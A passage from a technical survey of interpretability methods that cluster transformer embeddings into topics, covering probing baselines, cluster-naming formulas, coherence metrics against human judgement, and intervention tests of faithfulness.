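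Finding topics in averaged embeddings is not evidence that the network computes them, because the word counts already contain the topics and averaging preserves the counts. Evidence about the network requires a comparison with a baseline that keeps the counts but lacks the training, such as random word vectors or an untrained copy of the network.

### Topic structure in trained transformers

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, made such a comparison and also worked out why training should produce topic structure. They studied a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in masked words, on artificial documents in which every word belongs to exactly one topic. They proved two main results, each with part of the network frozen:

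- If attention treats all positions equally and only the word vectors can change, the best word vectors have larger dot products, on average, for words of the same topic than for words of different topics.
- If the word vectors can't change, the best value matrix (the part of attention that determines what each word passes on) links words mainly to others of the same topic. With that matrix in place, the best attention weights also favour words of the same topic, provided that documents contain enough topics.

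This small network uses topic structure to predict the masked word. Each visible word raises the scores of words from its own topic, and the sum of these contributions gives the prediction. But the network predicted almost as well when only its word vectors were trained as when all of it was, and many different attention patterns gave exactly the same error. Knowing that a network uses topics therefore isn't enough to tell where it represents them.

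To study real networks, Li and colleagues fitted a 100-topic LDA model to Wikipedia, kept the most probable words of each topic and assigned each word to one topic. They then divided the average cosine similarity between words in the same topic by the average between words in different topics, and did the same for attention weights. A ratio of 1 means that sharing a topic makes no difference.

| Network | Ratio for word vectors | Ratio for attention |
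|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT, untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The untrained BERT shows that the effect comes from training. The sizes of the ratios are harder to compare because they depend on how similar the vectors are overall. If training raises the cosine between same-topic words by 0.1, the ratio is 1.2 when different-topic words have a cosine of 0.5, and 6 when they have a cosine of 0.02.

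These word vectors come from the lookup table, before the network adds any context. RoBERTa has the highest ratio here, yet the clusters from its last three layers were the worst among the three networks Thompson and Mimno tried. So topic structure at the input doesn't guarantee good clusters near the output.

### Recovering topic mixtures from a network's vectors

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, asked whether a whole document's topic mixture can be read off a language model's vectors. Their reason for expecting this comes from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about sequences whose probability doesn't depend on their order. For such a sequence, the best prediction of the next word is

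$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\; d\theta.$$

It averages the predictions of all possible mixtures $\theta$, weighting each by its probability given the text so far. A network that predicts such text perfectly must therefore behave as if it had inferred the mixture. Real sentences depend on word order, but Zhang and colleagues argued that the topics of those sentences mostly don't.

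They first generated 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each from an LDA model with five topics, and trained small networks on them. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen network's vectors as input, to predict each document's true topic mixture. These are the shares of documents for which the probe correctly identified the largest topic. Higher values of the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ make the documents more mixed and the task harder.

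| Method | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Small BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| Word vectors trained for the task | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |

In the third row, word vectors trained together with the probe, without a language model, did better than both networks. The probe might therefore have done most of the topic inference itself, given any vectors that identify the words. To test this, Zhang and colleagues created five collections from five different topic models, trained a network on each, and tried to decode the topics of every collection from every network. The next-word transformer did well only on the collection it was trained on. The contrast was weaker for BERT. So the transformer's vectors had adapted to the topics in its training data and did more than identify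 the words.

For natural text, they used existing language models, with the mixtures from LDA models of 20 or 100 topics as targets. The table gives the accuracy for the largest topic.

| Network | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20 Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
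| BERT | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2, untrained | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

Random guessing among 20 topics would be right 5% of the time, but an untrained GPT-2 was right 58% of the time on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which illustrates the random-vector effect. Training raised this by 29 percentage points, a clear gain but far smaller than the trained network's lead over random guessing.

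Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but did hardly better, and on WikiText-103 with 100 topics it did worse. The probe seems to measure something that a small network already provides, which makes sense because LDA computes its mixtures from word counts alone. The natural-text tests also did not include a comparison with task-trained word vectors, which had done very well on artificial data.

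The probe recovered both a 20-topic and a 100-topic description from the same GPT-2 vectors, performing well above the untrained baseline on each. The two descriptions divide the texts differently, so recovering one of them can't show that the network itself uses those topics. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that their LDA topics matched whatever topics a language model forms internally.

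Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, found similar evidence in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. On news articles, a linear probe on a trained LSTM's state explained 62% of the variance in topic proportions, compared with 13% for an untrained LSTM. They also tested language models with a built-in topic model. With one clear exception, these predicted text no better than a plain LSTM of similar size, perhaps because the plain LSTM had already learned the useful topic information.

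### Information a network keeps for prediction

Experiments on artificial sequences can separate the information a network needs for prediction from other information available to it. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, in which each token depends on the current state. The best prediction requires the probabilities of the next state, given the tokens so far. A linear probe on the latest token's vector identified the most probable state 91% of the time. One token later, when those probabilities were out of date, a probe recovered them only 67% of the time.

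Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) studied the geometry of such probabilities in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Their process has three hidden states, and its mathematics predicts that the possible probabilities form a fractal inside a triangle. They found a plane in the transformer's vectors in which the points formed that fractal. This simplex is stronger evidence about the network than one made of averaged word vectors, because the probabilities depend on the order of the tokens and averaging fixed vectors could not have produced it.

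Even when text comes from a fixed set of topics, a network may predict it well without storing those topics. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*) trained one-layer transformers on single-topic documents and compared the transformers with two ideal strategies. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size and $D$ the number of topics.

The first strategy only counts. After $t$ words, of which $n_a$ were the word $a$, it predicts

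$$p(\text{next word} = a) = \frac{n_a + 1}{t + V}.$$

With 32 words in the vocabulary, a word that appeared 15 times in the first 96 gets a probability of $16/128 = 0.125$. The formula doesn't use topics, so it works equally well for a topic that never occurred in training. The second strategy is to store all $D$ topics, work out which of them best explain the document so far, and predict from those.

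When there were many topics, the transformers first learned to count and switched to stored topics only with more training data. They switched when the number of training words exceeded roughly $D \times V$, the number of probabilities needed to specify $D$ topics over a vocabulary of $V$ words. For 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that is about 16,000. Performance on new topics showed which strategy a network had learned. In one experiment with a vocabulary of 64 words, a transformer trained on 32 topics did worse on new topics than if it had given every word the same probability. One trained on 8,192 topics did equally well on new and old topics.

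A network that counts must represent the counts, and documents on the same topic have similar counts, so its vectors should form topic clusters even though it has stored no topics. Clusters alone therefore can't show which of the two strategies a network uses.

### Decodable information and information in use

A property is decodable if a classifier can recover it from a network's vectors. The network uses the property if its behaviour depends on that information. The results on natural text show that topics are decodable, which is a weaker finding than showing that the network uses them.

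*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of the gap. A network's final state records a property $Z$, which is 0 or 1, and the network gives its two answers the scores 0 and $Z - 2$. The first answer always has the higher score, so the network always chooses it, even though $Z$ can be read perfectly from both the state and the scores. Whether the network "uses" $Z$ here depends on what counts as behaviour. The second answer's probability rises from 12% to 27% when $Z$ changes from 0 to 1, so $Z$ would matter if the network sampled its answers from these probabilities.

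Trained networks show the gap too. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process balanced brackets. Probes could read off how deeply nested each bracket was, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in an image network. Replacing certain middle-layer vectors changed how many objects the network counted, although probes could recover little about the count from those vectors.

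Clustering can also miss decodable information that makes up too small a part of the vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined a speech network tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover speech sounds from the network's top layers, but they accounted for a negligible share of the variance there, so k-means would probably have missed them.

A probe may succeed by detecting a different property from the one it is meant to detect. If most idioms in a collection occur in sports reports, a probe for idioms could be detecting sport. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) checks for this by training a probe on texts from one topic, then testing it on new texts from that topic and on texts from other topics. A large drop in performance on the other topics suggests that the probe relied on topic.

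In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. The features that aligned most closely with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the language model's answers. Examining the probe was not enough to find those, so they had to remove features and observe the result.

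Some evidence suggests that topic directions can affect what a language model writes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, took pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, averaged the differences between their vectors, and added a multiple of that average to a model's vectors while it summarised news articles. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, an LDA-based score for the chosen topic rose from 0.14 to 0.25 when they added twice the average and fell to 0.02 when they subtracted the same amount. Asking for the topic in the prompt raised the score only to 0.16. Adding larger multiples made the summaries repetitive and introduced false facts.

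So the model's later layers respond when a topic direction is added. But adding it can give the vectors values they rarely have normally, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when it writes an ordinary summary. The direction also came from texts chosen to differ in topic, whereas a direction between two k-means centroids might mix topic with source, length or language, and adding it could change the summaries for any of those reasons.

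## Naming the clusters

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups of vectors. People can read the groups as topics only once the groups have names, and most methods take those names from the texts instead of the vectors.

### How BERTopic chooses a topic's words

BERTopic uses a variant of TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. Grootendorst treats all the documents in a cluster as one long text and gives word $t$ in cluster $c$ the weight

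$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\!\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is its count across all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. The words with the highest weights become the topic's top words.

Take two clusters of hotel reviews that each contain ten words once the common ones are gone, so $A = 10$.

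| Word | Count in cluster 1 | Count in cluster 2 | Logarithm | Weight in cluster 1 | Weight in cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| noise | 3 | 0 | 1.47 | 4.40 | 0 |
| lift | 2 | 0 | 1.79 | 3.58 | 0 |
| breakfast | 1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
| view | 0 | 1 | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |

The clusters are named "noise, lift, room" and "breakfast, room, view". "Room" is the most frequent word in cluster 1, but it ranks third in that cluster's name because it is just as frequent in cluster 2.

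Now suppose the vectors had separated these reviews by tone. Cluster 1 contains the angry reviews and cluster 2 the pleased ones, and the anger shows in capital letters and exclamation marks, which the word counts ignore. The angry guests mostly complain about noise and the pleased ones mostly praise breakfast, so the formula names the clusters after noise and breakfast even though they differ in tone. Someone reading the names would look in cluster 1 for a cheerful review that mentions noise, but it is in cluster 2. The formula can't prevent this mistake because it doesn't use the vectors.

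The logarithm lowers the weight of widespread words, but never to zero. If two clusters have 5,000 words each and "the" occurs 300 times in each, its weight is $300 \times \log(1 + 5000/600) = 670$. A word that occurs 40 times in one cluster and never in the other has a weight of only 193. This is why users of BERTopic normally remove common words first. Kardos, Kostkan and colleagues (2024) ran BERTopic on unprocessed text in *S³* and found that a topic's top ten words were sometimes all common words such as "the".

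### Names taken from the vectors

Some methods name topics from the vectors. Top2Vec, an earlier method similar to BERTopic, gives each word its own vector and names each cluster with the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its centroid. Grootendorst objects that this assumes a roughly spherical cluster. The centroid of a crescent-shaped cluster can lie in the empty space inside the curve, where the nearest words may describe none of the cluster's documents.

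Kardos and colleagues look for statistically independent axes in the document vectors instead of clusters, and treat each axis as a topic. They then run every vocabulary word through the same encoder and measure how far it lies along each axis. The words at the negative end can also help readers by showing what the topic contrasts with. The top words rarely included common words, even on unprocessed text.

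Names of this kind give some information about where the documents lie in the vector space, but they have two limits. The encoder processes each vocabulary word alone, so "metal" gets the same vector whether the collection is about foundries or bands. The method can also only choose names from the vocabulary, so if exclamation marks separate two groups of texts, each name will still consist of whichever words lie closest.

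### Topic models trained to reproduce word counts

In a neural topic model, the words shape the topics from the start. Bianchi, Terragni and Hovy (2020), in *Pre-training is a Hot Topic*, built one called CombinedTM that also uses contextual embeddings. One network, the encoder, receives a document's word counts together with its Sentence-BERT vector and turns them into a topic mixture. A second network, the decoder, turns the mixture into a probability $\hat y_v$ for every vocabulary word $v$. Training adjusts both to reduce

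$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_v n_v \log \hat y_v + R,$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs in the document and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the mixtures close to a chosen distribution. A topic's top words are those whose probability it raises most.

The embedding is only an input, and the first term of the loss depends on which words occur, so the topics have to express differences in vocabulary. Consider "The vaccine is safe" and "The vaccine is not safe". If the analyst removes common words, including "not", both sentences have the same word counts, so the same prediction is best for both. The embedding may well distinguish them, but preserving that distinction in the topics would not reduce the loss. Tone can affect the topics only to the extent that angry and pleased writers use different words.

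A neural topic model trains new networks to predict word counts from the embeddings, and these networks keep only what helps with that prediction. The model is therefore less likely than clustering to give a subject-matter name to a group formed by punctuation, but its topics are also weaker evidence about the network that supplied the embeddings.

Bianchi and colleagues compared six models on five collections, and theirs had the highest average coherence on four. On 20,000 Wikipedia abstracts, it scored 0.18, against 0.14 for the same kind of model without embeddings and −0.05 for LDA. On the fifth collection, newsgroup posts, it scored 0.10, against 0.13 for a model that used ordinary word vectors.

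### Topic models trained on a language model's answers

*Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* replaces the word counts with a different target. It gives a small language model a document and a prompt that asks for a one-word label of the theme. The model doesn't write the label. Instead, the method reads the model's scores for the next word, keeps those for a vocabulary of 2,000 words and turns them into probabilities:

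$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell_V}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\ell_V$ contains the scores, and a larger temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. Suppose "hockey" has a score of 6, "money" 3 and "pain" 0. With $\tau = 1$, "hockey" gets 95% of the probability. With $\tau = 3$, the value used in the main experiments, the three words get 67%, 24% and 9%. The topic model then learns to reproduce these probabilities from the language model's final vector.

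One of the newsgroup posts complains about a hockey trade without using the word "hockey". A target made of word counts gives probability only to words in the post, such as "million", "paid" and "draft", but the language model's target also includes "hockey". Topics learned from the language model's target therefore reflect how the model would answer one particular question, rather than the vocabulary of the texts. The prompt asks about the theme, so tone should have little effect. A prompt asking for the writer's mood would presumably produce topics about mood from the same texts.

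The change of target had a large effect. On short posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, a standard neural topic model had a purity of 0.27. The new target and input raised it to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the language model. With the smallest language model, purity was 0.74. Going back to word counts and their usual loss function lowered it by 0.36, and the loss function alone accounted for only 0.02 of that drop. Keeping the new target but taking the input vectors from a separate encoder lowered purity by 0.22.

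This target is better suited than word counts to describing a network because the language model computes it. But it covers only the model's answers to one prompt, restricted to 2,000 words. Across five wordings of the prompt, the topics' diversity and purity differed by more than random variation between runs would explain, but their coherence scores did not.

### Clustering compared with neural topic models

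In *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether neural topic models justify their extra complexity. They clustered sentence embeddings with k-means, picked words for each cluster, and compared the results with LDA, BERTopic and several neural models. They used newsgroup posts, BBC news articles and M10, a set of texts averaging six words.

They used two coherence scores, NPMI and $C_v$, and a diversity score, which is higher when topics share fewer top words. The table gives $C_v$, then diversity, averaged over five choices of the number of topics. The k-means rows include a UMAP step.

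| Method | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| CombinedTM | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.44 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| BERTopic | 0.53 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| k-means, Sentence-BERT | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| k-means, RoBERTa | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.71 |

Simple clustering of embeddings from a good sentence encoder did at least as well as the neural models and ran faster. But it did worse than CombinedTM on the newsgroup posts when the embeddings came from plain RoBERTa, which Thompson and Mimno had also found to cluster badly.

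The rule for picking each topic's words mattered about as much as the encoder. Zhang and colleagues applied four rules to clusters of the newsgroup posts, with the encoder and the number of topics fixed. Average $C_v$ ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and diversity from 0.44 to 0.69. The neural model CombinedTM scored 0.60, which is within that range, so whether clustering beats it can depend on how the words are picked after clustering.

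Their best rule multiplies a word's ordinary TF-IDF score by $\log(K/K_t)$, where $K$ is the number of clusters and $K_t$ is the number that contain the word. In the hotel example, "room" and "breakfast" occur in both clusters, so their scores are multiplied by $\log(2/2) = 0$. The second cluster's name changes from "breakfast, room, view" to just "view", though the cluster still contains the same reviews. The effect is weaker with more clusters, but the example shows how the rule can raise the diversity score while making the description worse.

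### Coherence and human judgement

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the most common coherence score, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(u, v) = \frac{\log\bigl(p_{uv} / (p_u\, p_v)\bigr)}{\log(1/p_{uv})}.$$

Here $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the shares of short text windows, often ten words long, in a reference collection that contain the words $u$ and $v$, and $p_{uv}$ is the share that contain both. If two words each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.5%, their score is $\log 50 / \log 200 = 0.74$. Words that occur together only as often as they would by chance score 0, and words that never occur together score −1. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words.

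*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) recounts why NPMI became the standard. Researchers first judged topic models by how well they predicted unseen text, but in 2009 Chang and colleagues found that models which did better at this tended to have topics that people found *less* coherent. In 2014, Lau and colleagues showed that NPMI agreed with human judgement. But they had tested it on classical models such as LDA, and researchers went on to use it for neural ones.

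Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. They then trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles and had at least 15 people judge each sampled topic in each of two tasks. In the rating task, people scored from 1 to 3 how well the topic's top words went together. In the intrusion task, they saw five of the top words plus one from another topic and had to find the intruder.

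D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. Across individual topics, NPMI correlated with both human measures at between 0.27 and 0.48 for most reference collections, which is too weak for choosing between models. In a simulation, even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the findings that one set of topics was significantly better than another were wrong.

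Individual topics show where the score and the readers part ways. All five of these come from the *New York Times* articles.

| Some of the top words | NPMI | Average rating | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
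| city, mayor, state, officials, county | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the first row fill the newspaper's financial listings, so they constantly occur within ten words of each other, but few readers know them. The second and third rows are death notices and property listings, which are kinds of document as much as subjects. The words make sense only to someone who knows the newspaper prints these notices and listings. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that the human tasks may be flawed too, because a general reader is a poor judge of a specialised collection.

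A later test, *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), more closely resembles how researchers use topics. People read 15 top words and seven documents from a topic and named the category. They then judged how well seven further documents fitted that name. If a topic is good, the documents the model associates most strongly with it should also fit the name best.

On Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, LDA agreed best with the human judgements, followed by Bianchi and colleagues' type of model and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics, documents the model ranked higher fitted the topic's name less well. This may be partly because BERTopic gives each document a single topic, which leaves relevant documents out of the others. NPMI did not help pick out the good topics, as its correlation with the human results was between −0.18 and 0.01. There were only eight topics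 per model and collection, so the order of the models is less certain than the failure of NPMI.

### Why coherence can't measure faithfulness

Even a coherence score that agreed perfectly with readers would only show that a topic is plausible. NPMI depends only on a list of words and a reference collection, so two networks that produce the same list get the same score, even if only one of them uses the distinction between the clusters in its predictions.

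Scoring the documents as well as the words doesn't solve this. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) uses language models to check, among other things, whether a topic's words match the content of its documents. This check would reject the name "noise" for reviews that never mention noise, but the angry hotel reviews do mention it, so the name would pass. The human test in *ProxAnn* has the same limit unless it includes documents that separate the two explanations, such as a cheerful review about noise. A name that also passes that test correctly describes the cluster, but the network may or may not use what the cluster's documents have in common.

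### A thousand clusters from BERT

Earlier studies had mostly tested BERT for categories that linguists already used. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried to find BERT's own categories by clustering its vectors and then asking people what the words in each cluster had in common.

They took 250,000 sentences from news articles published in 2018, about five million tokens, and cut the tokens down to about 210,000. They grouped the vectors from each layer into 1,000 clusters with a hierarchical method, which starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the total squared distance from the centroids. Three annotators then read the words from 279 randomly chosen last-layer clusters in the sentences where they appeared.

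The annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 were about meaning, 11 about spelling, 10 about word form and one about position in the sentence. Some distinctions between clusters were fine, such as one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and a neighbouring one of decimal numbers used for sums of money. The annotators also looked at 187 clusters, each paired with its nearest relative in the hierarchy, and judged that 142 of the pairs would make a meaningful larger group.

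Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags such as "plural noun" matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation patterns matched 23%, and the other schemes matched 10% or less. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, 50% of the clusters matched. They concluded that BERT had learned categories of its own that only partly follow traditional grammar.

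Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common at the input and became rarer with each layer, while clusters matched grammatical categories best in the middle and upper layers.

These figures depend on three decisions as well as on BERT.

Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred only once, grammatical words such as "of", and every word that occurred more than ten times. They did this to limit memory use, since clustering 200,000 vectors this way already takes about 400 gigabytes. The filter removed about 96% of the tokens. It also made the clusters more varied. An average cluster has 210 tokens, and no word can supply more than ten of them, so it must contain at least 21 different words. Without the limit, some clusters might have consisted of one common word repeated hundreds of times, which would not have counted as a new category. Rare words are often names and specialised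 nouns, which may help explain why 152 of the labels were about meaning.

The 30% figure is for 1,000 clusters and would change with a different number. With 210,000 clusters, every token would be alone and match its own tag perfectly, while a single cluster would match no tag. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones, after two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. This is a sensible way to get readable groups, but it doesn't show that BERT has about 1,000 categories. The tags also came from classifiers built on BERT, which could have made the match look somewhat better than it is.

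The annotators counted a cluster as meaningful if its words shared any recognisable property of meaning, grammar, spelling or position. This is a generous standard, and their agreement on it was good but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Random sampling alone makes the 87.1% uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The figure would be more informative about BERT if it were compared with the share of meaningful clusters from an untrained copy, or from vectors without context.

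The names can also go beyond the evidence. One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues called it feminine roles and took it as a sign of gender bias, because the sentences didn't say whether the person was a woman. They may be right, but "people who look after a household" fits these words as well. Checking which of BERT's clusters contain "Dads" and "butler" would help decide between the names.

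### Names that change with the corpus

A name can fit every text an analyst looks at and still not fit the texts in another collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with single neurons (single positions in BERT's vectors). They computed a vector for each of about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values.

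The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer differed between collections. Those from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia started with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. An analyst with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a confident name. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

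Pairs of annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and for 82% of randomly chosen directions in the vector space. Both saw a pattern in only 14% of the control sets of random sentences, and just one did in another 38%. People find some patterns in random sentences, but not enough to explain the results for neurons.

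Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of the vector space, so the highest values on a neuron come from a different region for each collection. Second, neighbouring vectors within a region belong to similar sentences, so the top ten sentences for any direction nearly always have something in common.

Some directions kept their meaning across collections. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, but that is far more than chance would produce. The words involved were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "was".

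A cluster's name, like a neuron's, may reflect only the collection used to choose it. After k-means, the centroids divide the entire vector space, including regions where the original collection had no texts. Suppose someone uses the two hotel centroids to sort letters to a bank. If the vectors separate texts by tone, the angry letters go to cluster 1, and its top words might now be "fee, card, queue", even though the network and the centroids have not changed. Naming the same clusters on a second, different collection is therefore an easy check. Here it would show that "noise" was the wrong name and strongly suggest that the cluster's texts share an angry tone.

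### Labels written by language models

Many researchers now use language models to name clusters. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, distinguish *characteristic* labels, which list distinctive terms from the documents, from *descriptive* labels, which summarise them as an expert might. When they gave ChatGPT a list of terms that included "standard model, higgs, lhc, minimal supersymmetric" but not the word "particle", it produced the label "Particle physics". Large bibliographic databases such as OpenAlex already use labels of this kind.

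Descriptive labels are easier to read than keyword lists, but Murray and colleagues found that their quality was only at or near that of the lists. They also note that keyword lists are more specific. A reader can tell from "bedroom, bath, taxes, broker" that a cluster consists of property advertisements, but not from a label such as "Housing".

A machine-written label can express only what the model can infer from its input. A model given only the top words can't recover tone or format if the words don't show it. For the angry hotel reviews, it would turn "noise, lift, room" into something like "Room noise", which is easier to read than the list but still leaves out the anger.

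*TopicMerge* (2026) shows the model a fixed number of actual texts from each cluster, for instance 32. It chooses texts that differ from one another as much as possible, so the label has to cover the whole cluster and not just its centre. A model given 32 angry reviews on different subjects could identify the anger. But *TopicMerge* asks for common themes and includes example labels from the dataset in the prompt, which steers the answer towards subject matter.

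*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) has a language model suggest several names based on a cluster's most important terms, then ranks them by how close their vectors lie to the cluster's centroid. This ranking can rule out a name that lies far from the documents, but it can't add one that the model never suggested. If all the suggestions are about rooms and noise, the cluster can't be named "angry reviews".

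Language models name topics much as people do. In *ProxAnn*, one topic from the US bills had the top words "fuel, credit, revenue, internal, property". GPT-4o wrote one of its four labels and people wrote the other three: "Renewable Energy Tax Credits and Incentives", "Renewable energy tax and biofuel", "Energy tax credits, Alternative fuel credits" and "Energy Tax Policy". When judging whether further documents fitted a name, the best language models agreed with the group about as well as a single human annotator did. Hoyle and colleagues point out that one stand-in annotator can't replace several people, because disagreement between people is a sign of a bad topic.

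This agreement makes language models a convenient source of plausible names. It doesn't make the names more faithful, since people and models read the same words and texts and can make the same mistake. Testing a name requires texts for which the competing explanations predict different clusters. For the hotel reviews, four would be enough: an angry and a pleased review about noise, and an angry and a pleased one about breakfast. If the clusters follow tone, both angry reviews go to cluster 1, and the name "noise" is wrong about the angry breakfast review and the pleased noise review.

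## Testing whether clusters describe the network's computation

To find out whether a network uses the difference between two clusters, researchers have to intervene by changing a vector, running the remaining layers and checking what happens to the output.

### Two conditions for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness without specifying what to measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns their definition into two conditions that an analyst can check. Whether each condition holds depends on the chosen set of interventions.

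The first condition is agreement: the description must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Let $\ell_y$ be the score the network gives to output $y$. If the description implies a change of $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ and the actual change is $\Delta\ell_y$, agreement requires

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for a stated tolerance $\xi$. In the invented customer-message example, suppose an analyst predicts that moving a message's vector from the "billing" cluster to a "delivery" cluster will lower the fast queue's score by 3. With a tolerance of 0.5, an actual fall of 2.8 satisfies the condition. A fall of 0.2 doesn't, however sensible the clusters look.

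The second condition is validity, which means that the interventions must put the network into states that its training covered. Otherwise the output may only show how the network extrapolates. Masking a word is a valid way to test a model that was trained to fill in masked words, but replacing a vector with zeros isn't valid if such vectors never occurred in training.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if it meets three more conditions. The variables in the description must be part of the computation (nativeness), their human descriptions must be accurate (interpretation), and the variables together must account for a stated share of the prediction (coverage). Their own model, Steerling-8B, computes each output score by adding contributions from labelled concepts and an unexplained remainder.

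Clusters that an analyst finds after training can't satisfy nativeness, because no layer of the network takes a cluster label as input. The network therefore doesn't compute with these 100 topics, but the labels may still summarise what later layers respond to in the vectors.

Intervening on vectors can provide evidence for the clusters without providing evidence for their names. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The variable may have exactly the predicted effects even though its label is incomplete. Similarly, moving a vector out of the "billing" cluster changes the queue, although the dashes are the real cause. Showing that the name is wrong requires changing the texts.

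### Replacing vectors by centroids

The most direct check is a substitution test. It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, cluster its vectors on one set of texts, and compute the centroids.
2. Run the network on new texts and record its output probabilities $p$.
3. Run it again, but at the chosen layer replace each vector by the nearest centroid. The later layers then produce probabilities $\tilde p$.
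4. Compare $p$ with $\tilde p$.
5. Repeat the comparison on texts unlike those used for the clustering.

The simplest comparison is how often the two runs give the same top prediction. A finer one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

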